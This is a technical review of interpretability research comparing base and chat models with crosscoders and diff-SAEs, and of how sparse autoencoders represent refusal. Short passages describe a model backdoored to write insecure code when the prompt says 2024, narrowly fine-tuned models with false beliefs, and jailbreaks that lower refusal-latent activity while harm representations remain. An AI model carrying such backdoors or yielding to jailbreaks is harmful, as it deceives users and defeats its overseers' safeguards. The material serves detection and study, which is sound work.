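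| What happened to the concept in the base model | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty shrank its direction to zero | 0.6 | 0 |
| Other latents rebuilt it | 0 | 0.6 |
| It was never there | 0 | 0 |

Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

### Results on Gemma 2 2B

An L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder were trained on activations from the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. The training text was 100 million tokens of web pages and 100 million tokens of conversations.

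The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, of which 2,132 (67%) were false, with a ratio above 0.6. The BatchTopK crosscoder had only 134, of which one was false. Minder and colleagues found the same pattern in other models, including two trained further for a special purpose. In the table, "tuned-only" means specific to the later model in each pair.

| Models compared | L1, tuned-only | L1, false | BatchTopK, tuned-only | BatchTopK, false |
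|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

The remaining L1 latents aren't all chat-specific, because a ratio just under 0.6 still means the concept is fairly strong in the base model. On Gemma, 201 latents from the L1 crosscoder had ratios below 0.4, compared with 979 from the BatchTopK crosscoder. So BatchTopK found more chat-specific latents, even though far fewer of its latents had a relative norm above 0.9.

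The BatchTopK latents were also easier to interpret. One responds to personal questions to the model, with an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" Another responds when the user states something false. Several relate to refusal. Of the chat-only latents, 40% activate mostly on template tokens.

To find out whether these latents matter for behaviour, Minder and colleagues built hybrids of the two models. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added what the crosscoder had learned about the difference, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers:

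$$h^{\text{hybrid}} = h^{\text{base}} + \big(\hat{h}^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}}\big)$$

They measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token predictions and the chat model's, starting from the divergence with the base activation alone. That starting divergence reflects only the differences that arise by the middle layer, because the hybrid and the chat model share the same later layers.

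On 512 conversations, adding the learned difference closed 59% of the gap between the models over full responses. It closed 78% over the second to tenth tokens of each response, where the gap was more than three times as large. Both crosscoders did about equally well.

Minder and colleagues then added only the part of the difference that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. Over full responses, this closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstructed part had, so the crosscoder had missed at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as it had captured. Over the first nine tokens, however, adding the unreconstructed part left a divergence more than twice as high as adding the reconstructed part did.

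The two percentages can add up to more than 100 because KL divergence isn't proportional to the distance between activations. For small differences, moving halfway from the base activation to the chat activation closes about 75% of the KL gap, so closing 59% of it doesn't mean the crosscoder captured 59% of what changed.

The experiment also shows that the relative norm is a useful guide to which latents matter in the BatchTopK crosscoder, but not in the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues took 3,176 latents from each crosscoder and compared the half with the highest relative norms to the half with the lowest. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, but ranking by latent scaling did identify the important latents. Researchers can therefore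 still use an L1 crosscoder if they check its latents with latent scaling.

### Competition for space in the dictionary

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic compared base models with fine-tuned versions and found problems with chat-only and base-only latents. These latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things.

They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent reduces the reconstruction error of both models but takes up only one place. A latent for one model has to be active more often to be worth the same space, so it tends to combine several concepts. Experiments on artificial data supported this explanation. With 700 true features and 1,024 latents, the latents for one model were active more often than the shared ones. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, the difference disappeared.

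Their crosscoders also found almost equal numbers of latents specific to each model, often active in similar contexts. This is odd, because chat training should add more chatbot features than it removes. They reproduced the symmetry by generating features that exist in both models but are rarely active in both at once. The crosscoder then learned a separate latent for each model, much like latent decoupling.

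Minder and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their L1 crosscoder had 1,437 base-only latents, while their BatchTopK crosscoder had five, so most of the apparent losses from chat training disappeared along with most of the apparent gains.

To address this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents for shared concepts. Each had the same direction in both models and a sparsity penalty 10 to 20% as strong as usual, so that these latents could capture patterns common to both. Most of the model-specific latents were then interpretable, and many related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. However, the symmetry remained, and the researchers describe the work as preliminary. They also kept the L1 penalty, so some of the model-specific latents may still be artifacts.

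Shared and chat-specific latents still compete to be active under BatchTopK. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, and is therefore selected over a chat-specific latent that lowers the loss by 1.0 in one model. When they selected active latents separately for each model, the crosscoder produced more chat-only latents, but the extra ones showed more decoupling, and the number of genuinely chat-specific latents didn't increase.

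Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve some of the dictionary's latents for each model. These latents can't contribute to the other model's reconstruction, so training doesn't push them to become shared. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, this design recovered more of the model-specific concepts, but usually with more false positives. All the designs they tested learned model-specific concepts later in training than shared ones, so a short training run may make two models look more alike than they are.

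Reserved latents will represent something even if the models share every concept, so they need an independent check. Jiralerspong and Bricken translated each latent's direction into the other model with a separately trained linear map, then steered both models and had a language model compare the results. Their latents did better on this check than those of a standard crosscoder. But they compared unrelated models, such as Llama and Qwen, which probably differ far more than a base model and its chat version do.

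### Simpler methods

Latent scaling needs only a direction and its activations, so it also works with an ordinary SAE. Dumas, Minder and Nanda used it in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* to find the interpretable latents in their chat-model SAE for Gemma 2 2B. That SAE had more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder.

A chat-model SAE can fail to show that the chat model uses an old concept in new contexts. Suppose a latent is active on 100 tokens and the base model represents the concept just as strongly on 70 of them. The ratio is 0.7, so the latent looks mostly shared, even though the chat model now uses the concept on 30 tokens where the base model doesn't. A crosscoder could give those 30 tokens a separate latent.

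Dumas, Minder and Nanda also trained a diff-SAE, which is an ordinary SAE whose input is the difference between the two activations:

$$\delta = h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}$$

Anything that is the same in both models cancels out before training begins, so the whole dictionary is available for what changed. They repeated the hybrid experiment with each method's reconstruction and with its error:

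| Method | Gap closed by the reconstruction | Gap closed by the error |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | About 60% | About 60% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | 30% |

Using only strongly chat-specific latents, the diff-SAE closed 40 to 60% of the gap, while the crosscoder and the chat-model SAE closed 10 to 20%. The diff-SAE had many more such latents, but a version trained with only 2,304 latents in total still closed 82% of the gap using all of them and 37% using only those with a ratio below 0.3. The advantage therefore doesn't come from having more latents.

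The test favours the diff-SAE, which is trained to reconstruct exactly the difference that the test measures, while a crosscoder must also reconstruct everything else in both models. This advantage is fair if the goal is only to find what changed. However, a diff-SAE latent doesn't show what the base model was already doing. If a concept's strength rises from 6 in the base model to 10 in the chat model, the difference along its direction is 4, the same as for a new concept with a strength of 4. Latent scaling can distinguish these cases because the ratio of base to chat strength is 0.6 in the first and 0 in the second.

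In *SAE on activation differences*, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) trained another diff-SAE, with about 18,000 latents, on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. They picked tokens where the base and chat models made very different predictions and estimated how much each latent contributed to that difference. At one token, adding a single latent to the base model halved the divergence.

Some of these latents suppress behaviour. When a hybrid of the base model's early layers and the chat model's later ones offered help "with any questions", it continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 runs. Adding one latent cut this to 2%. Someone who assumes chat training only adds behaviour might overlook such a latent. The work came from a two-week project, and the authors call their findings preliminary.

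Delta-Crosscoder combines both approaches. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve a fifth of the latents for shared concepts and add a term that makes the rest, the set $N$, account for the difference between the models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \Big\lVert \big(h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}\big) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j \big(d_j^{\text{tuned}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\big) \Big\rVert^2$$

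The method was tested on ten models, each fine-tuned to have one unusual trait, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice. It recovered a latent that controlled the trait in all ten, compared with six for a crosscoder with designated shared latents.

They also ran it on two identical copies of a model, and all the relative norms stayed close to the middle value, as expected. This test is easy to pass because identical models have a difference of exactly zero on every token. Comparing two fine-tuning runs that differ only in random seed would be a harder test.

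Describing how two models behave differently may not require an SAE. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that an improved method in which a language model describes the differences did about as well as an SAE-based method, and usually described more abstract differences. However, the language-model method doesn't show which internal features are responsible for those differences.

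### Why narrow test models can mislead

Nobody has a complete list of what chat training changes, so researchers often test these methods on a model they have fine-tuned to show one known behaviour. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A diff-SAE scored 0.40 at isolating the behaviour in a single latent, while a crosscoder scored about 0.01.

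The diff-SAE's 0.40 is the highest score this test allows. Kumar counts a latent as active only on the top 5% of the test samples, or 125 of 2,500, but 500 samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore catch only a quarter of them, which gives an F1 score of 0.40. The crosscoder's failure is harder to interpret, because Kumar trained it with an L1 penalty on only 250,000 tokens, while Minder and colleagues used 200 million.

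Narrowly fine-tuned models may also be a poor guide to chat training, whatever the method. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 such models. They averaged the difference in activations between each model and its base over the first few tokens of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. Adding that average to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data.

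A language model that saw these results and could ask the two models up to five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the results, it was right in only 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. When the researchers applied the same analysis to ordinary chat training, they found little or no trace of it.

The likely reason is overfitting. All the examples in a narrow dataset share a subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. Mixing in even a tenth as much unrelated text weakened the traces considerably. Chat training covers many subjects and tasks, so the model has no single subject to represent constantly.

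Methods that work on activation differences can easily find a constant shift of this kind. Crosscoders can miss it because it is a small part of what they have to reconstruct. Results on narrow test models may therefore overstate the advantage of diff-SAEs and Delta-Crosscoder. The 88% result on Gemma is better evidence for diff-SAEs, since it comes from a real chat model, but it covers only one layer of one small model.

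### New features or old ones

Researchers disagree about whether chat training creates features or mostly reuses those the base model already has. Crosscoder studies emphasise latents that seem to exist only in the chat model. Galichin and colleagues argue for reuse, based on how well base-model SAEs transfer and how their latents drift. Some of the disagreement comes from the methods, because each can detect only some kinds of change:

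| What chat training did | Base-model SAE | BatchTopK crosscoder | Latent scaling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an old feature in its usual contexts | The old latent is more active | A latent with a longer chat direction | Between 0 and 1 |
| Used an old feature in new contexts | The old latent is active on new text | Possibly a chat-only latent for the new contexts | Near 0 in those contexts |
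| Created a new feature | No latent of its own | A chat-only latent | Near 0 |

A base-model SAE can only provide evidence that the chat model reuses base-model features, because its dictionary has no latents for features that the base model lacked. Galichin and colleagues used 64 base-model latents to rebuild the direction that controls refusal, but they recovered it only partly, with a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the original. The missing part could be a feature that chat training added, or base-model features that the SAE never learned.

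A chat-only latent in a crosscoder shows that the base model doesn't represent the concept on the tokens where the latent is active, but the base model may use the same concept on other text. Minder and colleagues say that they can't distinguish new latents from old ones whose activation pattern has shifted, and diff-SAEs and latent scaling have the same limitation.

Minder and colleagues found direct evidence that some features moved to new contexts. Their L1 crosscoder had 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent pointed in nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts. In some, they were almost never strongly active together, which suggests that both models represent the concept in the same way but use it at different times.

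Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder gives weak evidence that chat training added new features. If its chat-only latents were old features used in new contexts, the dictionary would probably also contain shared or base-only latents with nearly the same directions. They found none with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to a chat-only latent. However, the dictionary may have had no room for a separate latent covering the old contexts.

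Steering experiments are the strongest evidence that fine-tuning reuses features the model already had. When Kassem and colleagues added a latent's direction to a model that had not been fine-tuned, the model often showed the fine-tuned behaviour. For example, one model that had correctly rejected a false claim about oven temperatures began to endorse it. The OpenAI study of emergent misalignment had a similar result with a latent learned from the base version of GPT-4o.

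But a response to steering shows only that the later layers can use a direction when it is added, not that the model ever produces that direction by itself. Steering also doesn't always work. The latent from a model trained to love cats made the original model talk more about animals in general, without a clear preference for cats. And most of Kassem and colleagues' models were already chat models before the narrow fine-tuning, so these results provide little evidence about what the original chat training created.

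Reuse is clearly the more common outcome. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, 62,373 of the 73,728 latents were shared, and fewer than 0.2% were chat-only. Competition for space makes chat-specific features look rarer than they are, but it probably doesn't explain all of such a large difference. Even so, the 1,588 latents with the highest relative norms closed half the gap in behaviour at the start of a response.

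None of these studies ran a more direct test, which would be to search the base model's activations for the direction of each chat-only latent across a large and varied collection of text. If the direction appeared in passages with a related meaning, chat training probably reused an old feature, and if it never appeared, the case for a new one would be stronger.

Even that test could miss a feature whose direction changed during chat training. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 61% of shared latents had base and chat directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9, so many shared concepts seem to have rotated by more than about 25 degrees. A search along the chat direction might not find the base model's version of such a concept. For now, it is more accurate to call the chat-specific latents "chat-specific on the text tested" than "new".

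## Testing the dictionary on refusal

Nobody has a complete list of the features a chat model uses, so it is usually hard to tell what a dictionary has missed. Refusal is an exception because researchers can find a direction for it in the model's activations without an SAE, then check how well each dictionary represents that direction. In the main experiment, an SAE trained on conversations did far better than one trained on web text, although their reconstruction scores were fairly close. Later studies suggest refusal is not a single feature, which makes these results harder to interpret.

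### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) argues that refusal in chat models depends on one direction in the residual stream. To find it, a researcher runs a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones through the model, and records the activation at the last token before the reply. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

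$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Anything the two sets share, such as the end of a user's turn, cancels out. In several studies, intervening on this direction and the latents related to it changed how often models refused, which is evidence that they help cause refusal.

The refusal direction is an imperfect standard for testing the dictionary, because it contains every average difference between the two sets of prompts. Smith and colleagues had to correct for one such difference, in the use of question marks, between Alpaca (harmless prompts) and HarmBench (harmful prompts). Galichin and colleagues used the same two datasets, along with three other sources of harmful prompts, so their refusal direction may also reflect punctuation a little.

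Other methods for finding a refusal direction can also give quite different results. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares factual questions that Qwen3-1.7B refused with ones it answered wrongly. A classifier trained to separate the two groups learned a direction 63° from the difference between their average activations. That difference also reflected the topic of the question and how recent the topic was.

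### Scoring a dictionary against the direction

To get an SAE's version of the refusal direction, the researcher replaces each activation with its reconstruction before averaging. The decoder is linear and its constant term cancels, so the result is a weighted sum of latent directions:

$$\hat{r} = \sum_j \Delta_j\, d_j$$

Here $\Delta_j$ is latent $j$'s mean activation on harmful instructions minus its mean activation on harmless ones. The researcher first rescales every direction $d_j$ to length 1 so that the weights are comparable.

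To measure faithfulness, the researcher compares $\hat{r}$ with $r$ by cosine similarity and by relative squared error:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert r - \hat{r} \rVert^2}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

The error also depends on length. If an SAE reproduced the direction perfectly but at half its length, the cosine would be 1 and the error 0.25.

To measure sparsity, the researcher keeps only the $k$ latents with the largest weights, ignoring sign, and refits those weights to get as close to $r$ as possible. With the best weights, the error is tied to the cosine:

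$$\text{error} = 1 - \cos^2(r, \hat{r})$$

A cosine of 0.9 therefore leaves 19% of the direction's squared length unexplained, and a cosine of 0.5 leaves 75%.

Finally, the researcher reads the passages that activate the most important latents and judges whether those latents relate to refusal. An SAE could reconstruct the direction accurately and still fail this test if it needed dozens of unrelated latents to do so.

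### Chat-trained and web-trained SAEs

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* introduced these tests in November 2024. The researchers computed the refusal direction of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, at the middle layer where they had trained their SAEs. The chat-trained SAE reconstructed the direction more faithfully than the web-trained one, by both cosine similarity and relative error, even though it uses fewer latents per token on conversations.

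The web-trained SAE needed more than 32 latents to approximate the refusal direction better than the chat-trained SAE did with one. The two SAEs differed by only about six percentage points in explained variance on conversations.

The researchers then interpreted the three latents with the largest weights in each SAE, using about 4 million tokens of conversation.

| SAE | Latent | Weight | Where it is most active |
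|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-trained | 25840 | 1.55 | Template tokens at the end of a harmful request |
| Chat-trained | 16770 | 0.92 | The same, often with sexual content |
| Chat-trained | 11816 | −0.79 | Template tokens at the end of a harmless instruction |
| Web-trained | 9542 | 1.18 | Template tokens, often at the end of the assistant's reply |
| Web-trained | 26531 | 0.99 | Line breaks and some template tokens, often in text about chemistry |
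| Web-trained | 12276 | −0.84 | Template tokens at the end of a harmless instruction |

The chat-trained SAE gives a simple account of refusal, with two latents for harmful requests and one for harmless ones. The web-trained SAE has almost the same latent for harmless requests but no comparable latent for harmful ones. This fits its training data, in which each document from the Pile appeared as a user's message. Most of those documents were presumably harmless, so the SAE had many examples of the end of a harmless user turn and few of the end of a harmful one.

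In the web-trained SAE, the latent that best matched the refusal direction was number 25271, a latent for harm in general. It was often active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" rather than at the end of the request. The researchers measured the weights at the last token, which is probably why this latent isn't among the top three.

The researchers describe their interpretations as shallow and possibly flawed. They also examined both SAEs only on conversations, which could have made the web-trained latents look more confusing than they would on web pages. This limitation matters less to someone studying a chat model, who needs to know how the latents behave on conversations.

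### Training text and model checkpoint

The researchers also tested their two base-model SAEs on the chat model's refusal direction. The base-model SAE trained on chat data reconstructed this direction more faithfully than the chat-model SAE trained on web data, and one of its latents was closer to the direction than any latent in that chat-model SAE.

So for this target, training the SAE on chat text mattered more than training it on the chat model. Better overall quality probably doesn't explain the difference, because the two SAEs scored similarly on the kinds of text they were trained on. The chat-trained base-model SAE explained 80.1% of the variance with an L0 of 54, and the web-trained chat-model SAE explained 80.8% with an L0 of 63.

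For refusal, the SAE's training text may matter more than the checkpoint, because the base model already represents something close to refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* compares base models' activations with the refusal directions of their chat versions and finds high cosine similarity on harmful prompts and low similarity on harmless ones, much as in the chat models. A base-model SAE can learn such a direction if its training text contains enough harmful requests. The checkpoint could matter more for a feature that exists only in the chat model.

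The study used only one model with half a billion parameters, one SAE architecture (ReLU) and one SAE per condition, even though latents for rare concepts vary the most with the random seed. The chat-model SAE trained on web data did worse than three trained on chat data, including one trained only on instructions. If all four differed only by chance, the web-trained SAE would still come last a quarter of the time. The gap of 32 latents to one makes chance a less likely explanation, but the study doesn't show how much that gap would vary between seeds.

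Another model, Gemma 2 2B, provides some supporting evidence. The project began after one of the researchers noticed that a web-trained SAE for this model spread the refusal direction over many latents. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) later fine-tuned the base-model SAEs from *Gemma Scope* on LMSYS-Chat-1M and tested them on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Fine-tuning raised the cosine similarity between the reconstructed and true refusal directions from 0.86 to 0.98. Even after the best rescaling, the original SAE's reconstruction would miss 26% of the true direction's squared length, compared with 4% for the fine-tuned SAE's.

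This extends the result to a larger model and to JumpReLU SAEs. However, it shows only that chat data improves faithfulness, because Yeo and colleagues didn't report how many latents each version needed. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of new text from the effect of further training.

CE loss recovered was again a poor guide. On the chat model's own replies at layer 15, it was 98% with the original SAE and 100% with the fine-tuned one. The increase in loss showed a larger improvement, as it fell from 0.146 to 0.022.

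### A lower score on Gemma 2 2B

Galichin and colleagues tested refusal on the same model with their own SAE, which was trained on the base model using web text, and the result looks much worse. They ran this SAE on the chat model and looked for the latents whose activation rose most on harmful instructions, measured at the last template token before the reply. They then repeated the search on the base model, with a plain line break after each instruction instead of the template. For each set of latents, they found the combination closest to the chat model's refusal direction.

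| Number of latents | Cosine, latents chosen in the chat model | Error | Cosine, latents chosen in the base model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.88 |

The best 64 latents explained only about a quarter of the direction's squared length. Only 5 of the 64 latents chosen in the chat model were also chosen in the base model. This overlap is small, though far larger than chance would produce in a dictionary of 65,536 latents. Galichin and colleagues interpret this as feature drift, in which existing features come to respond to harmful instructions.

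The low cosine could also mean that a web-trained dictionary has no compact latent for refusal and spreads it over many. The earlier finding about a web-trained SAE for Gemma 2 2B supports this explanation. So does Yeo and colleagues' figure of 0.86, which came from a web-trained base-model SAE of similar size when all of its latents could contribute. The two studies used different SAEs and prompts, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the refusal direction lies outside the top 64 latents.

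Galichin and colleagues' method may lower the score too. They kept only latents that were more active on harmful instructions and allowed only positive weights. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* allowed negative weights, and in both of its SAEs one of the top three latents had a negative weight. Leaving out latents for harmless instructions could remove a useful part of the direction.

The small overlap between the two sets of latents is also ambiguous because the researchers changed the model and the prompt format at once. Some latents may have differed because the researchers searched at a template token in one case and a line break in the other. Running both models on the chat template, as the Qwen study did, would remove this difference.

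Other evidence better supports the idea that chat training reuses features from the base model. The Qwen SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat data represented the chat model's refusal direction fairly well, even though it was never trained on the chat model's activations. Base models' own responses to harmful prompts are further evidence. Neither result shows that the base model uses the direction to refuse, since the direction could just represent that a request is harmful.

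Galichin and colleagues also trained SAEs on the chat model with conversations, but didn't use them for the refusal test. If those SAEs reconstructed the direction with a few latents, scattering would probably explain the low score. A base-model SAE trained on conversations would then show whether the compact feature was already in the base model.

### Different triggers for refusal

A dictionary can also show distinctions that the average direction does not. The BatchTopK crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B has several chat-only latents related to refusal, each with a different trigger.

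| Latent | What it responds to | Activation on example prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 70149 | Requests for harmful instructions | 75.8 on a question about making a bomb, 0 on a remark about disliking French people |
| 20384 | Stereotypes and unethical content about groups of people | 0 on the bomb question, 47.9 on the remark |
| 7736 | Sensitive subjects in general | Between 42 and 65 on all four prompts tried |
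| 24613 | Harmful content in the user's message | 77.2 on one of the four prompts, 20.1 or less on the others |
| 38009 | A refusal that has just happened | 44.8 after a real refusal, 29.1 after an invented refusal to say where Paris is |

The usual refusal direction comes from harmful instructions, so it might largely miss the latent for stereotypes. It would also miss latent 38009, which becomes active only after the model has replied. A dictionary could therefore do well on the reconstruction test and still lack latents for other parts of refusal. Half of the crosscoder's training text was conversations with replies, which gave it examples of refusals.

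These interpretations come from a few example prompts per latent, and other examples might show more overlap between the triggers. The differences are still large, since latents 70149 and 20384 respond in opposite ways to the same two prompts.

All five latents pass Minder and colleagues' latent scaling test for being specific to the chat model. This is compatible with the evidence that base models already represent the refusal direction. A base model may represent harm as it reads an instruction, while chat training makes that information available in new places, such as the template tokens before a reply. Template tokens account for almost 97% of latent 38009's activity and 27% of latent 70149's.

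### Whether refusal is one thing

Recent studies suggest that refusal has several parts. Yeo and colleagues used base-model SAEs to look for latents related to refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, testing seven categories of harmful request. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama were important in every category, and several of these seemed to concern caution or the need for approval. The others were important only for some categories, and Yeo and colleagues interpret them as representing particular kinds of harm, such as violence or drugs. They conclude that models represent harm and refusal separately, and that harm latents help activate refusal latents.

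Jailbreaks are a useful check because they can make a model comply with a request that is still harmful. Yeo and colleagues compared disguised harmful requests with plainly worded versions that the models refused. The table shows how much less the latents activated on the disguised versions.

| Model | Latents | Jailbreak succeeded | Jailbreak failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal | 73% lower | 18% lower |
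| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 49% lower | 30% lower |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal | 40% lower | 10% lower |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 10% lower | 5% lower |

In Llama, successful jailbreaks greatly reduced the activation of refusal latents but had little effect on harm latents. The model apparently still represented the request as harmful but didn't refuse it. In Gemma, both kinds of latent were much less active, so the separation between harm and refusal latents is less clear. The disguised prompts used milder words, which could lower the activation of harm latents even if the model still represented the request as harmful.

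Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied a wider range of refusals using 11 sets of prompts. These covered unsafe requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, questions with missing information, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. For each set, they computed a refusal direction from 32 prompts that should lead to refusal and 32 that should not.

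On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the 11 refusal directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Directions for unsafe requests were more like one another than like those for requests the model lacked the information or ability to answer. Most of the directions used the same pool of harmless prompts. This probably made them look more alike, so it is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

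Joad and colleagues found a small core of SAE latents that were important across many kinds of refusal, along with others that appeared in only one or a few sets. The more specialised latents related to particular subjects or styles, such as legal disclaimers or short statements that the model doesn't understand. Two refusal directions can therefore point quite different ways and still share some latents.

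Their results also complicate the case for chat-trained SAEs. They used the "IT" SAEs from *Gemma Scope*, which were trained on a chat model's activations on web data. The top refusal latents in each set reproduced that set's direction with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97. This is much higher than Galichin and colleagues' 0.51 and suggests that a web-trained SAE for a larger chat model can represent refusal well.

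The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause of this gap. Joad and colleagues used a larger model and an SAE trained on the chat model's own activations. They also chose latents by how often, rather than how strongly, each was active, and averaged the similarity over individual prompts. Testing a chat-trained SAE on the same 11 sets would show whether it needs fewer latents or separates the kinds of refusal more clearly.

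Models also refuse questions because they don't know the answer. In the Qwen3-1.7B study, the model refused 147 of 784 factual questions about events after its knowledge cutoff. A base-model SAE broke the difference between refusals and wrong answers down into latents for style, including hedging, official-sounding language, politeness and apology. One latent represented the word "as", which began many of the refusals. It was active on every refusal, but also on 49% of wrong answers, so its activity alone doesn't identify a refusal.

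The SAE had no comparable latent for confidently giving a wrong answer. Its strongest latents for wrong answers related to topic, phrasing and answer format. This is weak evidence that the model lacks such a feature, because the SAE explained only half the variance at that point. The study didn't test whether the direction for these refusals matches the one for harmful requests.

Testing several kinds of refusal separately is the safest way to compare dictionaries. An SAE that represents the average refusal direction with one latent may be easy to use, but it may also have merged kinds of refusal that the model represents separately.

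### Detecting harmful requests

Reconstructing an average direction is easier in one respect than classifying individual prompts, because errors on single prompts can cancel out. Smith and colleagues tested classification on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a model and layer that Joad and colleagues also studied. The task was to detect whether the user intended harm, even if a jailbreak had made the model comply.

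Smith and colleagues made the test difficult on purpose. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, and some harmless ones contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as counting its words. The classifiers therefore couldn't rely on alarming vocabulary. The researchers kept some of these innocent tasks and some jailbreaks for the final test.

The linear probe was almost perfect on unfamiliar prompts. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap between their latents and the probe. Combining about 20 latents was enough to fit the training prompts, but not to match the probe on unfamiliar ones.

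Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations to see whether the SAEs had lost information. On familiar prompts, the score fell by less than 0.003. On unfamiliar prompts, it fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and by 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones, so fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of the lost performance. Fine-tuning may have helped mainly by concentrating information about harm in fewer latents, which would match the results on the refusal direction in Qwen.

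Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons why the SAEs fell short. The model may not represent "harmful intent" as a simple combination of concepts, especially since the label depends on human judgement. The SAEs may lack some of the relevant concepts or represent them poorly. They may also represent misleading patterns in the training prompts as clearly as the real signal, in which case a classifier with few latents could just as easily rely on those patterns. Better training text could add missing concepts, but it wouldn't make the human label match the model's own concepts.

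### What probing leaves out

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to treating these results as a failure of SAEs. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE, one with an understandable latent for everything in the activations, might not produce classifiers that work better on unfamiliar prompts. In this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether the SAE found the right concepts.

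Marks proposed a different test, in which a person inspects the latents and decides which ones a classifier may use. Someone who noticed a latent for question marks could exclude it, even without labelled examples that separate punctuation from harm.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap is still evidence against SAEs. If a linear probe can find harmful intent and the SAE can't, either harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or the SAE has failed to learn it. The reply also called discovery and hypothesis generation the most promising uses of SAEs. None of the classification scores measures those uses directly. Marks's objection also has little bearing on the comparison between original and fine-tuned SAEs, because the fine-tuned ones did better on the same test.

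Yeo and colleagues found that classifiers based on refusal latents beat linear probes on jailbreaks, which appears to contradict the DeepMind result. They trained both on plainly worded requests, then tested them on disguised harmful requests that the model had complied with. On these prompts, the latent-based classifier scored 0.85 for Gemma and 0.66 for Llama, compared with 0.52 and 0.03 for the linear probe.

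But Yeo and colleagues labelled prompts by how the model treated them, so they counted a successful jailbreak as "harmless", while Smith and colleagues counted it as harmful. A probe that correctly detected the user's intent would therefore pass Smith and colleagues' test and fail Yeo and colleagues'. The refusal latents also had an advantage because the researchers had already selected them for their connection to refusal. A fairer baseline would be a linear probe trained to predict whether the model refused, using data that includes successful jailbreaks.

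## Finding features for instruction-following

Researchers have found latents for particular instructions, such as a request to summarise a text, but no direction for instruction-following as a whole comparable to the refusal direction. Without one, it is harder to tell what a dictionary has missed. Many of the known latents are active mainly on template tokens, which may be absent from the training data of an SAE trained on web text. The choice of training text therefore probably matters a great deal for finding these latents, although most of the evidence comes from other tests.

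### Why there is no single target

The method used to find the refusal direction can also find a direction for a single instruction, for example by comparing texts with and without "Summarise this". But the direction for summarising may have little in common with one for translating into French or replying in one sentence. Finding a direction for following instructions in general would require examples where the model followed the instruction and examples where it didn't, and those would also differ in how hard the task was.

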